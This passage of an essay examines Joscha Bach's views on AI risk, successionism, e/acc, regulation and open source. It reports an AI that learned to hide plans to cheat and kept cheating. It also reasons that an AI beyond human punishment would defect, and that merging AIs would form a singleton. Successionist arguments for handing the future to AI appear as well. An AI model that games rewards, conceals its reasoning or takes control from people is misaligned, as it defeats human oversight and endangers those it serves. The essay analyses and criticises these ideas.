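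He told Trazzi that the idea resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. For example, each player might get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

Repetition can change this. Let *d* be how much a player values the next round compared with this one, and suppose that anyone who defects faces defection forever afterwards. Cooperating throughout is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + ..., or 3/(1 − *d*). Defecting is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperation is at least as good when players value the next round at least half as much as this one (*d* ≥ 1/2). Under tit for tat, a gentler strategy in which players copy each other's last move, the threshold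 rises to 2/3.

Bach said that players in an infinite game should basically never defect. That is too strong, because cooperation also requires patient players, and two players who expect each other to defect can keep defecting forever. Trazzi objected that people die, so their games are finite. Bach answered that the purpose of a life is to project agency into the future, for example through children. In terms of the game, caring about later generations raises *d*.

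This argument doesn't hold when one side can't punish the other. If humans could no longer affect an AI's payoff, it could take 5 points in every round. Its total would be 5/(1 − *d*), which is more than 3/(1 − *d*) however patient the AI is, so a longer game would only increase its gain. Bach's cancer example has the same limitation. He mentions the contagious cancers of Tasmanian devils, which outlive the animals they kill by spreading to new ones, and an AI that could run its own power stations and factories could similarly survive without humans.

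Bach accepts that cooperation can't depend on threats or trade. He wants an AI that cooperates because it has concluded that cooperating is right and because it shares a purpose with people. These motives would change the AI's payoffs. If it valued each point a human gained at two-thirds or more of one of its own, it would do at least as well by cooperating.

But intelligence may not supply a shared purpose. Bach describes Genghis Khan as hugely successful in evolutionary terms, with many descendants in power today. Bach is also the stronger party in his own relationship with cows. He became a vegetarian at 14 because he doesn't want them to suffer, even though they don't care about his suffering. Yet he would eat them if his survival depended on it, accepts that his children may choose differently, and says he has no rational argument that others should put animal suffering ahead of their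 own nutrition. A powerful AI might spare humans for similar reasons, but its successors might not.

### Successionists and their critics

Others have welcomed replacement more openly. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* reports that the roboticist Hans Moravec described himself in 1989 as someone who "cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century". Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports that Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, thinks it would be OK for humans to go if they were really holding the universe back. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio responded that people with such views were "playing dice with humanity's future".

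By 2026 this outlook was known as successionism and had a social scene. Sigal Samuel attended a symposium in New York on building a "Worthy Successor" and wrote about it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The organizer, Dan Faggella, asked the audience to think of consciousness as a flame and humanity as a torch that may not be its best carrier. Bach would probably agree with much of that. He would be less happy with a researcher from a major AI company who told Samuel that human extinction would be fine because AI had learned from human writing, so the human spirit would live on. A machine trained on human text could still be a golem that lacks consciousness.

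Samuel objects that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. Bach could answer that a conscious machine would be someone too. That would be a reason to treat such machines well once they exist, but not for the people alive now to give up their place.

The term "AI successionism" fits Bach only in part, since he expects coexistence and hopes for a merger. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the term obscures a larger group in Silicon Valley who also want posthumans to take over, but want to become those posthumans themselves. Bach's upload button puts him close to this group, although he cares much less than they do about remaining the same person.

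*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that such ideas spread because AI risk is painful to think about, and seeing replacement as desirable or inevitable eases that pain. Bach did tell Trazzi that people lose the fear of death once they give up the fiction of identity. The comfort these ideas offer doesn't make them false, but it is a reason to check them carefully.

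By December 2026 the debate had turned to "handoverism", the belief that people should hand control of the future to a very powerful AI, whether or not they survive alongside it. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) describes the view as mainstream among effective altruists and influential at Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just rejected it. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) opposes handing over control but considers every alternative he knows of at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI.

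Bach was close to handoverism in 2023. He told Trazzi that systems smarter and more conscious than people would one day make many of the decisions people make now, and make them better. But he added that this held only if people built the right AI, which he didn't see anyone doing yet.

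## Where Bach stands between the doomers and e/acc

Bach thinks that what people fear about AI depends partly on how they understand themselves. Early in the episode, he describes seven stages of self-awareness adapted from the developmental psychologist Robert Kegan. Infants at stage one react to the world, and young children at stage two have a personal self. People at stage three take their opinions from the groups around them. At stage four they work out for themselves what is true, and at stage five they realize that they can choose their values and identity. Advanced meditators may reach stage six, where they notice that their mind produces both the self and the world they experience. Stage seven is hypothetical and would require a mind that understands its own workings well enough to run differently.

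At 00:23 he applies these stages to AI. People at stage three worry that an AI will have racist or sexist opinions, because they expect everyone to absorb them. People at stage four, including most nerds, assume a smart enough AI will correct its own biases, but they fear it will turn them into paperclips because someone gave it the wrong goal. People at stage five worry that AI "is not going to be enlightened fast enough". An AI that can rewrite its own code can choose what to be, and it might become something like a control system for the whole planet. Bach thinks people could live with such a system only if it shared purposes with them. He doesn't believe developers can hardwire shared purposes by rewarding the answers human raters prefer. He wants researchers to work out how to formalize love and build it into machines, though he offers no method.

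Bach's own worry is the stage-five one, so the scheme places him ahead of most people he disagrees with. He denies that it is a ranking, saying "it's not that the next stage is better" and that many people live happily at stage three. He isn't sure it is a good model of development, since his own children didn't follow it. But in his interview with The Inside View, he said that Leahy was "still at this point" of treating preferences as fixed, which sounds like a ranking. He also credits Kegan with the claim that about 85 percent of people stay at stage three, but Kegan estimated in the 1990s that half to two-thirds of adults had not fully reached his fourth stage.

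Even an accurate account of who fears AI would not settle whether the fear is justified. Biased hiring software can keep people from getting a job no matter how independently they think, and an AI with the wrong goal would be as dangerous to a Buddhist monk as to a programmer.

### The dispute with Yudkowsky

When Fridman asked him to make the best case for Yudkowsky's warning, Bach said many people dismiss it with counterarguments he finds unconvincing. He said Yudkowsky's alarm "makes total sense" from Yudkowsky's perspective. Bach thought large-scale disasters might follow if machines gained control of processes that regulate life on Earth and people could no longer influence them.

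He then compared Yudkowsky to Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people between 1978 and 1995. He meant that both men fear where progress is heading, and made clear that he didn't think Yudkowsky would bomb anyone. Kaczynski believed that industrial society would destroy the environment and eventually humanity, and saw no option but to go back. Bach also thought Yudkowsky's *Time* article was risky, because a badly frightened reader might turn violent.

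Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again*, an essay about accelerationism, also groups Kaczynski and Yudkowsky as doomers. But Kaczynski wanted to destroy the whole technological system, while Yudkowsky wants to stop one technology and has long favored others, including ways to make people smarter and longer-lived. Yudkowsky's article did call for governments to destroy data centers that broke an international ban. That is drastic, but a state enforcing a ban is very different from a man posting bombs to strangers.

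Yudkowsky is pessimistic mostly because people know so little. According to Palladium, he thinks that nobody has even a plausible program for making AI safe, and that there would be no second chance after the first self-improving AI escaped control. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes a half-joking April 2022 post in which Yudkowsky wrote that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". He called his new strategy "death with dignity".

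Fridman mentioned that Yudkowsky had advised young people to prepare for a short life. Bach didn't find this useful. He compared it to betting that the financial system will collapse, which makes no sense because nobody could pay out the winnings. He concluded that people should bet on futures in which they, or the things they care about, are still around. This is sensible advice about saving for a pension, but it isn't an argument against trying to prevent a disaster. In his 2022 post, Yudkowsky measured dignity by how much someone's work improves humanity's chances of survival, however small those chances are.

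Bach's main objection is that Yudkowsky has tied himself to "a very narrow human aesthetic". He told Trazzi that Yudkowsky's ideal world would become boring and disgusting after a few hundred years. Trazzi replied that Yudkowsky only wants a delay so that people can build AI safely. The objection also doesn't address much of what Yudkowsky fears. He and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book that the AI companies' success would end life on Earth, as The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* explains. A planet of paperclips would be a failure by Bach's standard too. So their difference in aesthetics matters only if AI leaves something interesting behind, which Yudkowsky doubts.

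Bach told Trazzi that Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* had already made the point that AI would be very hard to contain. He conceded that anyone who wants a universe populated by beings that look and act human probably has to prevent AGI or keep it from spreading. That is close to Yudkowsky's policy, although Bach doesn't share the aim behind it.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book by Yudkowsky and Soares lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect. Their challenge is more direct than Bach's because it concerns whether the disaster will happen at all. Bach mostly accepts that it could and argues about how much of the loss would matter.

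### Paperclips, the basilisk and the singleton

Bach first expressed his doubts about e/acc as a joke. In a post that Fridman read out, he defined the movement as the belief that the Paperclip Maximizer and Roko's Basilisk will fight each other forever, leaving everyone else safe to enjoy free paperclips and a beautiful afterlife.

Both monsters come from the doomers' side of the debate. The paperclip maximizer is an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, so it turns everything into them. Roko's basilisk is an imaginary future AI that simulates people who didn't help create it and torments the simulations as punishment. Bach said the idea would be a good way to raise money for an AI company.

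Bach isn't afraid of the basilisk, because once it existed, punishing people couldn't change what they had already done, so it would have no reason to carry out the threat. The threat would work only if something made the punishment automatic, like the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, and nobody can set that up on behalf of an AI that doesn't exist yet. In 2026 Bach told Rutt that the future can in a sense cause the present, since agents act on their models of what is coming. That explains how the idea of a basilisk could frighten someone into helping, but the basilisk would still have no reason to punish anyone.

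The serious e/acc claim behind the joke is that rival AIs will balance one another, as companies and governments do. Palladium's essay says the movement aims to speed up AI by any means necessary while keeping any one party or government from controlling the process. It adds that many supporters don't take AGI seriously and use it as a political symbol. Bach directs his argument at the supporters who do take AGI seriously.

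Bach thinks the comparison with companies fails because AIs don't have separate bodies. Agents that share hardware can merge, and at 02:11 he suggests the rule that the merged agent must be at least as good as the better of the two. If agents keep merging, only one is left, which is why he calls a singleton "the natural outcome".

"Better" has no obvious meaning when two agents want different things, but they could still have a reason to merge. Suppose two AIs each control half of the available resources and have an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the total. If they fight, each can expect 40 percent of the original resources, half of the remaining 80. If they merge into one agent that divides its efforts equally between their goals, each gets the equivalent of 50 percent. A truce would also give them 50 percent each, but they would have to keep spending some of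 it on defense.

The calculation works only if each AI can trust the other to honor the deal. Programs might inspect each other's code, though a clever one could hide something. Today's AI systems also do have something like bodies, since they run in data centers owned by competing companies in different countries. And a merged agent might not stay merged. The Palladium article points out that life keeps dividing into small, selfish units because they outcompete larger ones that can't maintain discipline. Bach shows how a balance of AIs could collapse, but he doesn't show that it will.

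Guillaume Verdon, a founder of e/acc who posts as Beff Jezos, has argued that central control of AI is the greater danger, because systems run from the top adapt badly and are easier to corrupt. That is a good reason to want many AIs, but it doesn't explain what would keep them separate. Lasting rivalry wouldn't reassure Bach either, because he fears that warring AIs could destroy the planet's complex life. When Fridman compared the merger to Genghis Khan's "join us or die", Bach said the real Genghis Khan was worse, since his approach was mostly "die". Bach thinks people should worry about an AI that replaces others without absorbing anything from them.

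### Delay and regulation

On policy, Bach often sounds closer to e/acc. He told Trazzi that he neither feared a race to AGI nor thought faster was always better, but later in the conversation he said AI research was still too slow. When Trazzi defended a delay to make AI safe, Bach asked, "Whenever does anything get better when you delay it?" Trazzi suggested the Cuban missile crisis, when people held off from using nuclear weapons. Bach replied that this wasn't a delay, because nobody was planning to have the war later.

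Thalidomide is a better counterexample. In 1960 and 1961, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, held up approval of the sedative by repeatedly asking for more safety data. In the meantime, doctors elsewhere discovered that it caused severe birth defects. The drug harmed thousands of children, but very few of them were American. The delay worked because people learned more about the drug during that time, and a pause in AI would also work only if people used it to learn.

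Bach's practical objections to a pause are stronger. He suspected that someone could already build AGI by connecting a hundred or so existing language models, so a pause would have to roll back the technology and perhaps outlaw powerful chips. If researchers stopped working on large language models, they might turn to designs that need far less data and computing power and would be harder to control. He also argued that any country that can build AGI will want to do so before its rivals, as with nuclear weapons.

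FQxI's *Could AI Become Conscious?* reports that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing how fast companies improve their models, and that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said much the same later that day. By September 2026, then, the leaders of two of the main competitors had rejected the view that delay achieves nothing, though this doesn't prove that a slowdown would work.

Bach accepts some regulation, but he thinks rules should respond to problems that have actually appeared, as they did with cars and the internet. He told Trazzi that if regulators had tried to prevent every misuse of the internet in advance, they would have prevented the internet. He would require every new law to name a measurable benefit and a deadline, and would repeal it automatically if it missed the target. He also thinks that any company with a red team, which looks for ways a product could cause harm,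 needs a "green team" to look for the good that people lose when the company restricts it. His example was a man who saved his sick dog with a diagnosis from ChatGPT. He complained that later versions refused to give such advice.

Waiting for problems before acting does harm, even with cars. Congress first authorized federal car safety standards in 1966, when crashes were killing about 50,000 Americans a year. Societies can survive accidents on that scale and learn from them. If Yudkowsky is right that there is no second chance with AI, we could not wait for a serious accident and then fix the problem.

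Bach's main example of bad regulation was the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, which he feared would stop AI from modeling emotions. He wanted such tools for psychology and for tracking his own mental states. The final law bans systems that infer people's emotions only at work and in schools, with exceptions for medical and safety uses, so most of what he wanted remains legal. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess serious risks in advance and report serious incidents. Bach might dislike the advance assessments, but his own approach needs something like the incident reports, because lawmakers have to know about harms to respond to them.

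Some harms have now appeared. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organizations, with the AI carrying out most of the operation. Rules against this sort of misuse would meet Bach's standard.

### Open source

As a child in East Germany, Bach learned that corporations were totally evil, and he believed it. He later came to see many of them as surprisingly benevolent, and he thinks centralized companies are better at large, coherent designs. He told Fridman that making open source mandatory would deprive the world of a lot of beautiful work, and joked that this is why the Linux desktop is still ugly. But he considers it "absolutely vital" that open source survives, so that people can control their own systems and companies face real competition.

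Bach worried that large companies would use safety rules to shut out small ones. He imagined an approval process like the FDA's that would cost millions of dollars and stop "a small group of kids" from building their own language model. The worry was reasonable, since Altman had proposed a licensing agency to the US Senate that May. It also shows that Bach values competition among developers today, though he doubts that competition among AIs would last.

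Bach wasn't concerned about Meta publishing its Llama models, because he thought language models were "not very dangerous yet". But he said open source is not a good idea for research on pathogens. When Trazzi asked about open models as smart as people, he said he didn't have an opinion yet. The 2025 attacks make that question more urgent. Anthropic could ban the hackers' accounts because Claude runs on servers it controls, but a developer can't withdraw a model people have already downloaded.

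### Conscious AI as safety research

Bach wants safety researchers to work on conscious AI partly because he thinks current training teaches AI to lie. He told Trazzi that people lie either to gain an advantage or to avoid punishment, and that AI is being taught the second kind of lying. Developers penalize a model for saying certain things without giving it any way to work out why those things are wrong. Bach, who mentioned Germany's experience of both communism and fascism, doesn't trust anyone who behaves well only because of rewards and punishments.

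Some evidence supports the concern about training. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalized a model for writing down plans to cheat, it learned to hide the plans and often kept cheating. But this doesn't show that consciousness is the remedy, since people are conscious and still lie for both of Bach's reasons.

Anil Seth reaches the opposite conclusion about what researchers should do. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth (2026) argues that it is a bad idea to create AI that is conscious or AI that only seems conscious. If Seth is right that consciousness depends on life, Bach's program would probably produce AI that only seems conscious.

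### Bach in 2026

In May 2026, Bach still thought people should not fear AI, according to the show's description of the Vance Crowe Podcast episode *Joscha Bach on AI, Religious War, and Cyber Animism* (2026). By the same account, he thinks AI creates more jobs than it removes and is the most equitable technology ever built, because a plan costing $20 a month gives anyone access to "a thousand Einsteins". As in 2023, he blames most of the fear on media companies whose business model is under threat. He does worry, according to the podcast, about a coming religious conflict, for which he thinks people are badly underprepared.

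These reasons are much more ordinary than the ones he gave Fridman, and they don't address Yudkowsky's main worry, which isn't jobs. Twenty dollars is also about a week's income for someone at the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day. In 2023 Bach had expected "extremely large disruptions" that nobody could predict.

### The compass memes

Others have found Bach hard to place. About a year before their interview, Trazzi made a political-compass meme that sorted well-known people by whether they thought AGI would come soon and whether it would turn out well by default. He had heard Bach for perhaps an hour on Fridman's podcast, and put him next to Yudkowsky. Bach replied that he identified as a "longtermist doomer who thinks AGI is good".

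Bach told Trazzi that he is a doomer only in the sense that he expects machines to take over many human decisions. Most people who use the word mean something much worse. He placed himself between the physicist Michael Nielsen and roon, a pseudonymous AI researcher. He thought AGI could arrive any day or take 80 years, but considered the next few years more likely.

Trazzi's second meme used a larger grid and put Bach in an extreme corner, which Trazzi said was for people he didn't really understand. A third added an axis for Bach, measuring concern for artificial sentience, and placed him even further along it than Blake Lemoine, the engineer Google dismissed in 2022 after he claimed that its chatbot was sentient. Bach didn't like being grouped with Lemoine, who he thought had talked himself into mistaking a simulation of consciousness for the real thing. On an ordinary political compass,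 Bach put e/acc with the free-market libertarians and himself nearer the hippies, on the side of "maximizing freedom and love".

*Joscha Bach on Synthetic Intelligence annotated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes through one of Bach's earlier conversations with Rutt and points out that he described the function of consciousness in two different ways. Trazzi was more concerned about Bach's influence, and told him that someone who speaks to millions of people on Fridman's podcast could persuade many of them to work on AI risk. Bach answered that this would probably lock in a much worse future, in which suffering continues and nobody gains the power to redesign themselves.
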